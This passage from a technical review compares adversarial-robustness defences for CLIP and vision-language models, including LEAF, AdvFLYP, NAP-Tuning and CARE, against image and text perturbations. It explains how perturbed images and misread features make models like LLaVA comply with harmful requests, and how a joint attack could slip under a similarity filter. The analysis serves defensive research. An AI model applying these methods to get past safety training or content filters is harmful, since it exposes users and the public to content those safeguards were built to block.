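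For image generation, the attack edited the prompt to move its vector as far as possible from the original. A separate CLIP model then scored how well each picture matched the original prompt. After two edits, SDXL's score fell from 31.9 to 24.7 with its usual text encoders and from 31.8 to 27.1 with LEAF's robust ones, so LEAF reduced the drop by about a third. The benefit was less consistent after one edit. On captions from Flickr30k, another collection of photographs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored slightly lower with LEAF than with its original encoder (30.4 against 30.7).

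Two edits to MS-COCO captions also raised the share of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures that triggered its filter for sexual or otherwise unsafe content, from 0.64% to 2.16%. With LEAF, the share after two edits was 0.62%. The attack was not designed to produce such pictures, so an attacker with that aim might do considerably better against either encoder.

These results are more convincing than many figures for image defences, because the attack searched for new edits against each encoder instead of reusing edits that had worked on ordinary CLIP. The researchers also tried every possible single edit on 100 news items, an exhaustive check that has no possible equivalent for pictures, and found that LEAF reduced the worst movement these edits could cause.

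### AdvFLYP: the case for training only the image encoder

Xing and colleagues assume that an attacker can change only the picture. Their method, AdvFLYP, follows CLIP's original training by using one million pictures and captions from the web, instead of the ImageNet pictures and class names that TeCoA uses. It perturbs a batch of 256 pictures so that they match their captions less well, then trains the image encoder to restore the matches. The full version also penalises large changes in the encoder's output.

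The text encoder normally stays frozen. In an additional experiment, Xing and colleagues trained it as well, and then trained all of CLIP's modules. The table gives average accuracy over 14 image datasets for CLIP's ViT-B/32, with an attack budget of 1/255.

| Modules trained | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder only | 55.8% | 39.2% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| Image and text encoders | 53.8% | 35.7% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
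| All modules | 54.0% | 35.7% | 34.6% | 33.8% |

Training the text encoder as well lowered clean accuracy by two points and accuracy under AutoAttack by nearly four. Xing and colleagues speculate that the training distorted the text encoder for no benefit. Only the image encoder processes the perturbed pictures, so the captions should serve as a fixed reference for where it ought to place them.

That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and the training procedure may be partly responsible. One penalty compares how the new and original image encoders match pictures to captions. This comparison relies on the caption vectors staying fixed, but they change when the text encoder is trained too. The batches were also small compared with the 32,768 pairs per batch used to train CLIP originally, which may have made it harder to keep the captions well separated. Training both encoders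 on unperturbed pictures would help to show whether the attacks contributed to the decline.

Better text helped the image encoder when the text encoder stayed frozen. Xing and colleagues used a language model to describe every ImageNet picture, then trained on the descriptions instead of the class names. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.9%, compared with 33.9% for the strongest earlier method that used class names. Web captions gave 37.7%. Switching to CLIP's original loss while keeping the class names brought no improvement, so the richer descriptions probably account for most of the gain.

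Even the best version offers limited protection. It was trained only on attacks at 1/255, and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255.

### How far the two studies conflict

Xing and colleagues did not attack text in training or testing. Their experiment shows that changing the text encoder is a poor defence against perturbed images. They did not test whether the text encoder they left frozen would withstand an edited prompt, and LEAF's tests of ordinary CLIP suggest that it would not.

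Both studies found that retraining the text encoder lowered accuracy on attacked pictures, so neither supports doing it when only the picture is exposed. Adding LEAF to a robust image encoder lowered accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures from 47.6% to 46.0%, and the two larger models also lost accuracy under attack. The loss was smaller than in AdvFLYP, perhaps because LEAF keeps the text encoder's output close to the original.

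The choice therefore depends on the application. A classifier with fixed class names needs a robust image encoder, and an image generator that takes only text needs a robust text encoder. A service that accepts both images and text from untrusted users needs to protect both encoders, which slightly reduces accuracy on images. A defender can also use the text side against perturbed images without retraining, by learning prompts that adjust the class vectors, the image features or both.

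### Frozen or trained: the image encoder inside a chatbot

Large vision-language models such as LLaVA do not use CLIP's text encoder, because the language model reads the user's words directly. Malik and colleagues asked which parts of LLaVA should be trained on perturbed images. They computed the perturbations through the whole model and trained the projection layer and language model on the perturbed images, with the image encoder either frozen or trained as well.

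They started with an image encoder that had already been adversarially trained on a large set of images and captions from the web. The table gives scores under their strongest attack at 8/255. The captioning score is CIDEr, averaged over two datasets. TextVQA is similar to VQAv2 but focuses on text in the image.

| Adversarial training inside LLaVA | Captioning | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
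| None | 41.6 | 37.6% | 16.4% |
| Projection and language model | 43.5 | 42.8% | 18.4% |
| Projection, language model and image encoder | 35.1 | 39.2% | 14.8% |

Training the image encoder as well lowered the captioning score below that of the model that had no adversarial training inside LLaVA. Question-answering scores showed the same pattern, but those differences are less certain because each dataset had only 500 pictures and the margin of error on VQAv2 is about four points. Malik and colleagues conclude that further training damages the robust features the encoder has already learned. Their training attack took only three steps, so it may have been too weak to maintain those features.

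This result is consistent with AdvFLYP, where the image encoder was the right part to train, because the two started from different models. AdvFLYP began with ordinary CLIP, whose image encoder had no robustness for training to reduce.

Malik and colleagues also tried ordinary CLIP inside LLaVA, with the encoder frozen. Adversarial training cut the captioning score on clean pictures from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strongest attack was zero. The language model apparently could not learn to correct features that an attacker could still distort almost freely. Malik and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial training of such a model works only with a robust image encoder, and note that it also failed with ordinary CLIP in a concurrent study. But their results for ordinary CLIP cover only the frozen setting, so they do not show what would have happened if the image encoder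 had been trained as well.

### Attacks on the picture and the text together

None of these three studies tested an attack that optimises a picture and its text together. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that, because they trained the two encoders separately, such an attack might still succeed. The bottom row of their classification table combines two separate tests, one of attacked pictures with clean class names and one of attacked sentences with clean pictures. Malik and colleagues paired perturbed pictures with harmful written requests, but their attack optimised only the picture.

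The similarity formula shows why separate tests are not enough. Let u and v be the normalised vectors for a picture and its caption, so that their cosine similarity is u·v. If an attack moves the first by a and the second by b, the new similarity is

(u + a)·(v + b) = u·v + a·v + u·b + a·b

An attack on the picture alone changes only the second term, and an attack on the caption alone changes only the third. A joint attack changes both of these and the last term.

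Suppose a filter keeps any pair with a similarity of at least 0.25, and a certain pair scores 0.30. If the best attack on either input alone lowers the score by 0.03, the filter still keeps the pair at 0.27. Together, the same two changes would lower the score to 0.24, below the threshold, even if the last term were zero. That term can be as large as the product of the distances the two vectors move, so if each moves by 0.2, it could lower the score by up to another 0.04.

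Separate defences should still make a joint attack harder, because they shorten both distances, a and b. But FARE and LEAF shorten them only on average, for the attacks used in training, and guarantee no upper limit. Experiments would be needed to find out whether they leave enough margin. For short captions, a fairly simple test would be to list the most harmful single edits, run PGD on the image for each edited caption, and keep the worst pair.

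## A defence that corrects features at every layer of both encoders

R-Adapt overrides one attention step in the first block of CLIP's image encoder. NAP-Tuning instead adds small trainable parts to all 12 blocks of both encoders and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NAP-Tuning*, argue that distortion takes a different form at each depth and in each encoder, so each place needs its own correction. Their experiments show that the method is far more robust than simpler versions of it, but give much weaker support to that explanation.

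### AdvPT, which changed only the text

NAP-Tuning grew out of AdvPT, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*. A class sentence such as "A photo of a dog" enters CLIP's text encoder as a sequence of vectors. Prompt tuning keeps the class name and replaces the other words with M learned vectors:

[v₁, v₂, …, v_M, class name]

The learned vectors don't have to correspond to words. When Zhang and colleagues looked up the words nearest to the prompt they had trained on pet breeds, they found "stores", "sun" and "favorites".

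AdvPT uses 32 such vectors and trains them in three steps:

1. Attack every training image once with ten-step PGD at 8/255, pushing the image encoder's output away from its clean value.
2. Store the distorted outputs and set the image encoder aside.
3. Adjust the prompt until each stored output is closest to the text vector of its own class.

Across eight datasets, AdvPT raised the average accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 under a 16/255 attack from 13.6% to 37.0%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 66.8% to 77.0%, because the prompt was trained on labelled examples of each class.

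The attack in that test was weak. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the weights of both encoders but not the learned prompt, and their PGD attack pushed the image vector away from its clean value without aiming at any class boundary. When they let the attacker use the learned prompt in the NAP-Tuning paper, AdvPT's average accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.1% at a budget of only 1/255.

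The collapse is unsurprising, because AdvPT changes only the class vectors that CLIP compares with the image. Changing these vectors can move the class boundaries away from where a known attack sends images. But the image encoder still amplifies perturbations as much as before, so an attacker who knows the new boundaries can push images across those instead.

### Prompts and refiners in every block

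NAP-Tuning also puts learned vectors into the image encoder, where they join the class token and the patch tokens. Each block gets its own set:

h(l) = Block(l)( [V(l), h(l−1)] )

Here h(l−1) is the token table from the previous block, and V(l) holds the learned vectors for block l. The text encoder has a separate set for each of its blocks.

Image prompts can reduce the distortion a patch token receives through attention. The prompts are the same for every picture, so if a patch token puts 30% of its attention weight on them, only the remaining 70% of what it receives can contain distorted values. But they don't reduce the distortion already in the patch token, which continues along the residual connection.

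The TokenRefiner changes the tokens themselves. It is a two-layer network with a residual connection, and it processes every token before the block combines it with the prompts. Zhang and colleagues write its goal as

f(x_adv) + Φ(f(x_adv)) ≈ f(x)

where f(x) is the representation of the clean picture, f(x_adv) that of the attacked one, and Φ the learned correction. A perfect Φ would equal the feature distortion with its sign reversed. For a clean picture it would be zero, which the residual connection is supposed to make easy to learn.

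Every block in each encoder has its own refiner. Zhang and colleagues reason that an attack disrupts textures in early layers and shifts meanings in late ones, so a correction that suits one depth may not suit another. They also expect later refiners to improve on the corrections made by earlier ones. The separate refiners for images and text are meant to address each encoder's particular weaknesses.

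The training loss is simpler than this account suggests:

L = L(clean pictures) + α · L(attacked pictures)

Both terms are ordinary cross-entropy classification losses. The weight α follows an S-shaped curve over 90 epochs, from about 0.03 at the start to 2.5 halfway and nearly 5 at the end, so the model learns the classes first and robustness later. Neither term compares attacked features with clean ones, so a refiner that produced the right answer without restoring the clean features would do just as well in training.

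### Limits on what a refiner can cancel

A refiner receives a token without knowing whether anyone has attacked the picture. Suppose that the clean token is z and the attack has added Δz. After the refiner, the distortion is

Δz + Φ(z + Δz) − Φ(z) ≈ (I + J) Δz

where J is the Jacobian of Φ at the clean token. To shrink the distortion to a tenth, J has to multiply it by about −0.9. But the refiner treats small differences between clean pictures in the same way, so any that lie along that direction also shrink to a tenth. The correction costs little if attacks use directions that clean pictures hardly need, and it costs clean accuracy if they do not.

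The approximation holds only for small distortions, and a nonlinear refiner can treat large ones differently. But it cannot separate two pictures with the same representation. Salman and colleagues' attack made unrelated pictures nearly identical at the end of the encoder, and no function of that final representation could classify both correctly. A correction has to act before the representations become that similar.

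NAP-Tuning's clean accuracy suggests that it also changes how the model processes clean pictures. Accuracy fell from 85.8% with ordinary CLIP to 60.6% on Food101, and from 66.7% to 57.6% on ImageNet. On Flowers it rose from 70.7% to 96.1%, presumably because labelled examples help most where ordinary CLIP has learned the classes less well. The prompts may cause some of the losses.

Results from an earlier defence also suggest that a model can classify attacked pictures correctly even when their final features differ clearly from the clean ones. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presented FAP, which trains prompts in the first nine blocks of both encoders. Its loss keeps the class probabilities for clean and attacked pictures similar but pushes their image vectors apart. Adding the term that pushes the vectors apart changed robust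 accuracy from 37.7% to 39.2%. Repeated runs varied by about two points, so the gain could be due to chance, but the added term evidently did no harm.

### Results for each placement

Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP's ViT-B/16 on 11 datasets, with 16 labelled training images per class and a budget of 1/255 in both training and testing. They compared NAP-Tuning with prompts in the text encoder, in the image encoder, and in both. They tested two versions with prompts in both encoders, one with independent sets of prompts and one with sets linked by a learned mapping. The table gives average scores across the 11 datasets.

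| Trained parts | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary CLIP) | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Text prompts (AdvPT) | 73.9% | 0.1% |
| Image prompts | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| Independent prompts in both encoders | 51.1% | 16.6% |
| Linked prompts in both encoders | 54.5% | 10.7% |
| NAP-Tuning | 73.5% | 48.9% |

Text prompts gave the best clean accuracy but essentially no robustness. Nearly all the robustness of the prompt-only versions came from the image encoder, and independent text prompts added 0.2 points. This is expected when the attacker changes only the image.

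Linking the prompts appears to have done harm, but the effect did not recur on ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP with larger patches, where the linked prompts scored 10.7%, the independent ones 9.9% and the image prompts alone 10.4%. Zhou and colleagues had found that deriving image prompts from text prompts could make training unstable on some datasets. Training converged on text prompts that gave clean and attacked pictures the same scores, whether or not those scores were right. FAP avoided this by deriving the text prompts from the image prompts instead. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) mainly concerns text prompts but still includes a version that links the two encoders layer by layer.

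The refiners made by far the largest difference. NAP-Tuning scored 32.3 points higher than the best prompt-only version on ViT-B/16, and it reached 44.0% on ViT-B/32.

These scores probably reflect attacks on the defended model itself. Zhang and colleagues say the attacker has both encoders and the learned text prompts, although they do not explicitly mention the image prompts or refiners. They also ran two attacks that compute perturbations on other models. NAP-Tuning's average accuracy under these was 71.5% and 68.1%, not far below its 73.5% on clean images. The AutoAttack score would probably have been about as high if they had computed those perturbations on ordinary CLIP.

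### Stronger results for the same baselines

The versions with image prompts did worse on clean images than CLIP with no further training. On EuroSAT's satellite images, image prompts lowered clean accuracy from 48.3% to 28.1%, even though they had been trained on labelled examples of every class. This suggests poor training more than a limit on what image prompts can do.

Another group obtained much better results from similar prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models*, used the same encoder, datasets, budget and number of training images per class. Their own method, APD, trains prompts in all 12 blocks of both encoders with the help of a second CLIP model. This teacher processes the clean picture while the student processes the attacked one, and the student learns to match the teacher's class probabilities. Both groups report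 accuracy under 100-step PGD:

| Method | Zhang and colleagues: clean | PGD | Luo and colleagues: clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts | 73.9% | 4.4% | 74.4% | 3.9% |
| Image prompts | 54.4% | 21.0% | 73.6% | 39.7% |
| Prompts in both encoders | 51.1% | 20.5% | 71.0% | 43.8% |
| FAP | – | – | 75.3% | 45.3% |
| APD | – | – | 75.7% | 48.4% |
| NAP-Tuning | 73.5% | 49.9% | – | – |

The two groups report similar results for text prompts, but their results differ by 19 to 23 points wherever image prompts are used. NAP-Tuning's lead over APD under PGD is 1.5 points when Luo and colleagues' figure for APD is used.

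That is not a controlled comparison either. Luo and colleagues' attack moved each pixel by the full budget at every step, so it could not make fine adjustments. On the larger ViT-L/14, even their text prompts scored 38.0%. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.6% that Nie and colleagues measured for undefended CLIP of that size, because text prompts do not change the image encoder. On ViT-B/16, the similar scores for text prompts suggest that the two groups' attacks were about equally strong, but an attack can work well against one defence and poorly against another. All of Luo and colleagues' defences also lost considerable accuracy under AutoAttack, while NAP-Tuning fell only from 49.9% to 48.9%, so its advantage under AutoAttack may be larger than 1.5 points. Settling this would require running AutoAttack in the same way on well-trained versions of both.

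The training schedule could explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues describe training for 90 epochs with batches of 512 images. EuroSAT's 160 training images, spread over ten classes, fit into one batch, so 90 epochs give only 90 updates. Luo and colleagues used batches of four for 50 epochs, or 2,000 updates. Prompts trained with only 90 updates may have stopped far from their best values.

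An ablation points to a similar difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues removed the refiners from NAP-Tuning, training against five-step PGD failed to converge, and clean accuracy was 4.6% on ImageNet and 25.8% on Flowers. With two-layer refiners, clean accuracy was 54.4% on ImageNet and 96.1% on Flowers, and robust accuracy was 28.0% and 86.6%, respectively. Adding more layers to each refiner helped little. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the refiner is essential and that earlier prompt designs can cope only with weaker attacks during training.

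The ablation shows that this training recipe fails without the refiner, but not that robustness requires one, since Luo and colleagues obtained a similar PGD score without a refiner by training on two-step attacks. The ablation also conflicts with the paper's main results. NAP-Tuning without refiners should be much the same as independent prompts in both encoders, but that version had a clean accuracy of 63.8% on ImageNet in the main results and 4.6% in the ablation. The two tests must have differed in some way that the paper does not explain.

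The paper's AutoAttack average for FAP, one of the baselines, rose from 2.2% in the June 2025 version to 16.1% in the 2026 revision. NAP-Tuning's own average also changed, from 51.4% to 48.9%, but this only corrected an arithmetic error, since its original scores on the 11 datasets already averaged 48.9%. FAP's original scores did average about 2%, so its new figure must come from a different test or implementation.

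The higher figure is much more plausible. In Zhou and colleagues' evaluation, FAP averaged 17.4% on the same 11 datasets under the two main gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. Their test was harder because they trained FAP only on ImageNet, rather than on each dataset separately, and they used the smaller ViT-B/32. NAP-Tuning still leads FAP by nearly 33 points in the revised results, but the sevenfold change in FAP's figure is a reason for caution about the other baselines.

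### How many layers, and which ones

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of treated layers from 1 to 12. On average, both clean and robust accuracy rose as they added layers, but on ImageNet, accuracy with the refiners in place peaked at about four layers. Results on Food101 and SUN397, a scene dataset, were also best with an intermediate number of layers.

They attribute these peaks to mild overfitting, because 16 pictures per class may be too few for so many trainable parts. That is possible, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes supply 16,000 training pictures, a hundred times as many as EuroSAT. Another possibility is that ordinary CLIP already handles everyday objects and food well, so changing more of its layers damages more useful features. Repeating the test with more pictures per class would help decide between the two explanations.

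Adding layers also helped in studies of prompts without refiners. On StanfordCars, FAP's robust accuracy rose from 19.0% with prompts in two layers to 52.8% with eight and 57.3% with twelve. Luo and colleagues found that APD's robustness also improved steadily with depth.

In all three studies, however, treating more layers also meant training more parameters. The increase is large for NAP-Tuning. If a refiner's hidden layer is as wide as the tokens, each image refiner has about 1.2 million weights, and twelve have about 14 million. FAP trains 0.42 million parameters in total. Some of the gain from adding layers, and some of NAP-Tuning's lead over prompts alone, may come from the extra parameters.

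The ablation also does not show which layers matter, because it never moves a fixed number of refiners to different layers. If the treated layers always start from the input, as in FAP, every version includes the first block, so the results cannot show whether refiners in blocks 9 to 12 would work alone. A more informative test would put four refiners in blocks 1 to 4, then 5 to 8, then 9 to 12, with the same training each time. NeuroShield-ViT's much simpler correction failed when Islam and colleagues applied it only to the last layers, so it is not obvious whether trained refiners would work there.

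The distortion measurements leave the same gap, because the 2026 revision reports one figure for each method, not one for each layer. Readers can tell from that figure whether the defended model's features moved less under attack, but not where the reduction took place. The figure could be the same whether the first two refiners removed nearly all the distortion or all twelve contributed equally. Comparing the token tables before and after each refiner would distinguish these cases. It would also test the idea that early refiners repair textures and late ones repair meanings, for which the paper offers no direct evidence.

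The evidence about the two encoders is better, because the revision tests refiners in the image encoder alone and in the text encoder alone. However, the text refiner cannot be cancelling adversarial distortion in these experiments, because the class sentences are clean and the feature distortion in the text encoder is therefore zero at every layer. Anything the text refiner contributes must come from adapting the class vectors to the image features, as AdvPT's prompts do. Testing whether it could correct the effect of a misspelt or manipulated sentence would require attacks on the text.

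### Larger perturbations and unfamiliar classes

A budget of 1/255 is small, and robustness at that level does not carry over to larger budgets. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on Flowers, each at a different budget, and tested each one at four:

| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 96.1% | 86.5% | 67.0% | 17.1% | 0.1% |
| 2/255 | 94.2% | 87.2% | 75.3% | 38.1% | 1.3% |
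| 4/255 | 87.5% | 79.2% | 75.7% | 55.9% | 11.8% |

The model trained at 1/255 lost more than three quarters of its robust accuracy when the budget rose to 4/255. If a correction shrinks distortion by a fixed proportion, four times as much distortion leaves four times as much after the correction, which may be enough to change the answer. Flowers was also the dataset on which NAP-Tuning did best under AutoAttack, at 86.2%, so the standard model would probably score even lower on most of the other datasets at 4/255.

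Training at 4/255 raised accuracy at that budget to 55.9% but lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points. Accuracy falls steeply along each row, which is at least reassuring because it looks much more like the result of a direct attack than R-Adapt's nearly flat scores did.

NAP-Tuning also depends on labelled examples. With one training picture per class, its average accuracy was 14.1% on attacked pictures and 40.6% on clean ones, well below ordinary CLIP's 65.3% on clean pictures. With 16 per class, it averaged 49.8% on attacked pictures and 73.2% on clean ones.

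It is also unclear how much of NAP-Tuning's robustness would extend to categories missing from its training data. FAP's robustness extended only in part. When Zhou and colleagues trained FAP on half the classes in each dataset, robust accuracy was 38.1% on those classes and 21.9% on the rest, while clean accuracy was 70.5% and 49.6% respectively. Refiners have many more parameters to fit to the training classes, so they could lose more robustness on new ones. But a refiner that had learned to remove distortion regardless of the picture's content should lose less, so testing on new classes would help show whether it corrects features.

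## What happens when distorted features reach a language model

NAP-Tuning protects CLIP as a classifier. In a large vision-language model, the image features go to a language model that has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests. Unusual features can make it describe the image wrongly or answer a request it should have refused.

An attacker can use an image to attack a vision-language model in two ways. The first is to perturb the pixels so that the image encoder computes the wrong features, and the model may then describe a dog as a cat. The second is to put a harmful request in the image, for example as written text, which needs no perturbation. The encoder reads the text correctly, and the failure is in the language model, which complies. A more robust encoder may stop the first attack, but there is no reason to expect it to stop the second. The two overlap when an attacker computes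 a perturbation to make the model comply with a harmful request.

### Why patch tokens matter more than the class token

LLaVA passes CLIP's patch tokens, but not its class token, to the language model. A projection converts each patch token from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the length of the language model's word vectors, and the projected tokens join the tokens of the user's question in one sequence. *VEAttack*, which describes an attack that uses no question or label, includes two calculations about this path.

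The first concerns the projection. If W is its matrix, a distortion Δz in the patch tokens becomes ΔzW, and

‖ΔzW‖ ≥ σ_min(W) ‖Δz‖

where σ_min(W), the smallest singular value, is the least by which W can multiply a vector's length. The measured value for LLaVA-1.5-7B is about 0.597, so a distortion would keep at least 60% of its length. However, the inequality holds only for a single linear layer, and LLaVA-1.5's projection has a nonlinear step between two layers. A long distortion also need not change the answer.

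The second calculation compares the class token and the patch tokens as attack targets. An attack on the class token changes the pixels, which also disturbs the patch tokens. In one attention layer where every token attends almost evenly to all n patches, each patch token moves at most about 3/n as far as the class token. The combined length of the n movements is then at most about √n × 3/n, or 3/√n, of the class token's movement. With 256 patches, this is about 19%.

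This limit depends on strong assumptions. The proof leaves out the feed-forward steps and assumes that no earlier layer changes the size of the distortion and that the value matrix has a norm near 1. The measured norm in the last layer was 1.23, which raises the limit to about 25%.

The experiment is better evidence. On LLaVA-1.5-7B at a budget of 4/255, attacking the class token cut the caption score on MS-COCO from 115.5 to 25.5, while attacking the patch tokens cut it to 7.1. Accuracy on VQAv2 questions fell from 74.5% to 50.0% with the class-token attack and to 38.4% with the patch-token attack. Attacking both kinds of token did less harm than attacking the patch tokens alone, presumably because the search was split between two targets. All three attacks used cosine similarity to measure the distortion. The choice of measure mattered even more than the choice of token. When the search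 used Euclidean distance on the patch tokens, the caption score fell only to 39.6.

### Inside the language model

*VEAttack* gives much weaker evidence about what the distortion does after the projection. It uses t-SNE, a method for plotting long vectors in two dimensions, to show the first image token at successive layers of the language model. The layers form distinct clusters for clean pictures and scatter for attacked ones. Since t-SNE does not preserve distances, the plot cannot show whether the distortion grows. It also cannot show how the model combines distortion from different patches, because LLaVA's language model processes the sequence from left to right and the first image token receives nothing from later patches.

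The same attack hurt captioning more than question answering. Averaged over three models at 4/255, it reduced the MS-COCO caption score by 94.5% and VQAv2 accuracy by 45.2%. The proposed reason is that the model relies more on the image when captioning and more on the instruction when answering questions. Attention to the instruction averaged 0.35 for captioning and 0.47 for question answering, but attention to image tokens differed little, averaging 0.10 and 0.08. Guessing may matter as much, because a model can often produce a plausible short answer from the question alone.

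Distorting the language model's hidden states as well as the encoder's output took nearly four times as long as distorting the encoder's output alone, and barely changed the results. The caption score on MS-COCO was 7.3 for the combined attack and 7.1 for the encoder attack. For this kind of attack, distorting the encoder's output is evidently enough. But an attacker with access to the whole model and the correct answers can do more damage. One such attack reduced accuracy on TextVQA to zero, compared with 10.1% for the encoder attack.

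Adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder gives partial protection. At a distortion of 8/255, LLaVA's caption score was 3.7 with ordinary CLIP and 48.6 with FARE, less than half of FARE's score on clean pictures. These tests measured only accuracy, so they do not show whether FARE makes LLaVA more likely to refuse a harmful request.

### Features from the wrong layer

A language model's safety training can also fail when the picture is harmless and unperturbed. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) changed which encoder layer supplies the language model's image features. LLaVA-1.5 normally uses the second-to-last layer of a 24-layer encoder. Every layer's output has the same shape, so a program can stop at layer 18, for example, and pass that output through the usual projection.

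The researchers paired harmful written requests with ordinary pictures, such as a city skyline. LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision all became more likely to comply when they received features from intermediate layers. They suggest that these features are unfamiliar to the models because training used features from only one layer, so the refusal behaviour learned in training does not fully extend to features from other layers.

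A user who uploads a picture cannot choose which encoder layer supplies the features, so this is mainly a warning to engineers who shorten the encoder to save computation. It also suggests that a pixel perturbation could weaken refusals just by producing unfamiliar features, but the experiment did not test that.

Bachu and colleagues responded with Layer-wise Clip-PPO (L-PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model receives features from a chosen intermediate layer and writes a response, which a separate reward model trained on 160,000 human preference judgements scores. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, while limiting each update and penalising large departures from the original model. Ordinary PPO works the same way but uses the usual features. The image encoder and projection stay frozen, so L-PPO changes only how the language model reacts to the features.

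They applied L-PPO to LLaVA-1.5, training on harmful requests from the RedTeam 2K collection. The table gives the share of responses that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged harmful before and after this training. The first test set combines ten requests with ten pictures, the second contains held-out RedTeam requests, and the third pairs requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, with MS-COCO photographs.

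| Features from | Ten requests | Held-out RedTeam | AdvBench and MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–8 | 75.4 → 45.2% | 53.8 → 18.4% | 83.3 → 67.9% |
| Layers 9–16 | 70.0 → 47.5% | 49.3 → 9.6% | 53.5 → 37.8% |
| Layers 17–24 | 48.5 → 21.3% | 48.6 → 3.5% | 51.2 → 21.6% |

L-PPO made responses safer at every depth, although two thirds of the AdvBench responses generated from early features were still harmful. Accuracy on VQAv2 barely changed, from an average of 48.7% to 48.2%. These comparisons are with the original model, so they do not separate the benefit of training on intermediate features from that of more safety training of any kind. At least one of the safer responses was only a statement that the model did not understand the question.

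The effect of depth is less clear than the first column suggests. Before L-PPO, the three groups of layers differed by only about five points on the held-out requests. The last group includes the layer that LLaVA normally uses, so its average does not show how much safety the model loses when it takes features from a different layer. The reward model's scores, which Bachu and colleagues consider the most suitable measure, put the depths in the opposite order. On the ten requests, early features averaged 0.57 and late ones −0.52, where higher is better.

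The two measures can disagree because Llama Guard classifies a bare "yes, I can" as harmful, while the reward model penalises actual instructions more heavily. VQAv2 accuracy was 24.8% with early features and 74.1% with late ones. A model that makes so little use of the picture may agree to harmful requests more often but give less useful help.

### Removing unsafe directions from the language model

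In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) edited the language model's activations while it processed a request, instead of retraining it. They first blocked a few layers at a time to find which ones, when blocked, let more harmful requests succeed. The largest increases came from blocking layers 12–14 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layers 16–18 of LLaVA-OneVision-8B. These layers are in the language model, whereas Kim and colleagues attacked middle-layer value vectors in the image encoder. Since blocking these layers made harmful requests succeed more often, they were presumably helping the model to refuse, although the paper also describes them as carrying unsafe behaviour.

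In layers 16–18, bypassing the feed-forward steps raised attack success more than replacing attention with a plain average over tokens. The comparison is uneven, because bypassing removes the feed-forward steps entirely, while averaging only makes attention less selective. Fu and colleagues still chose to intervene on the feed-forward outputs.

Their method, CARE, collects these outputs for benign and malicious inputs, keeping the eighth of the tokens that score as most relevant. It then looks for directions u in which the malicious activations vary much more than the benign ones:

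C_m u = λ C_b u

C_m and C_b are the covariance matrices of the two groups, and λ is the ratio of their variances along u. If the variance is 4 for malicious inputs and 0.5 for benign ones, λ is 8. CARE puts the 256 directions with the largest ratios into a matrix U and replaces each activation h with

h′ = Ph + β(I − P)h_benign, where P = I − UUᵀ

The first term removes the part of h that lies along the unsafe directions, and the second adds back some of a typical benign activation. CARE does this once with directions learned from image tokens and once with directions learned from text tokens, then blends the results. UUᵀ removes the directions exactly only if they are at right angles to each other and have length 1. Solutions of this equation generally don't meet these conditions, so the method needs a further step that the paper does not describe.

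Fu and colleagues tested CARE on harmful requests from JailBreakV and MM-SafetyBench, two collections that use text and images. They also tested it on pixel perturbations computed to make the model either produce toxic language or comply with harmful instructions. These perturbations had a very large budget of 64/255. The table gives attack success on Qwen2.5-VL.

| Directions removed | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Perturbation, toxic language | Perturbation, compliance |
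|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 36.3% | 61.1% | 73.2% |
| Random | 22.3% | 36.1% | 64.4% | 73.1% |
| Text only | 10.7% | 26.7% | 46.1% | 30.2% |
| Image only | 14.3% | 17.5% | 15.5% | 27.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 8.7% | 4.6% | 10.7% |

Removing random directions had no effect, so the choice of directions matters. The table also shows that a remedy for one problem can work poorly on another. Removing text directions nearly halved attack success on JailBreakV but cut it by only a quarter for the toxic-language perturbations. Removing image directions worked much better than removing text directions against those perturbations, but somewhat less well on JailBreakV.

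The perturbation results probably overstate CARE's protection. As the budget grew from 16/255 to 64/255, attack success on the toxic-language task rose from 50.1% to 61.1% for undefended Qwen2.5-VL but fell from 14.1% to 4.6% with CARE. An attack optimised directly against the defended model should not weaken with a larger budget, because every perturbation allowed at 16/255 is also allowed at 64/255. As with R-Adapt, the researchers may have computed the perturbations on the undefended model. If so, larger perturbations may have caused more disturbance in the directions that CARE removes. An adaptive attack could follow gradients through CARE, as it could through R-Adapt.

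The size of the improvement on LLaVA-OneVision is also uncertain, because the undefended model's attack success rate on JailBreakV is 45.7% in one table and 22.0% in another. Both tables list 7.0% with CARE.

### Small differences between depths

Fu and colleagues then applied CARE at different depths and averaged attack success over each range of layers:

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
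| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 21.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.1% | 11.5% | 13.8% |

They conclude that the middle layers are the best place to intervene and that this confirms their search for safety-relevant layers. The differences are too small to support much of a conclusion. The middle layers beat the late ones by 2.1 points in LLaVA-OneVision and the early ones by 0.6 points in Qwen2.5-VL. If each figure came from 1,000 separate prompts, the margin of error would be about 2.6 points for LLaVA-OneVision and 2 points for Qwen2.5-VL. Testing every layer on the same prompts would make the comparison more precise, but 0.6 points would still be a trivial benefit.

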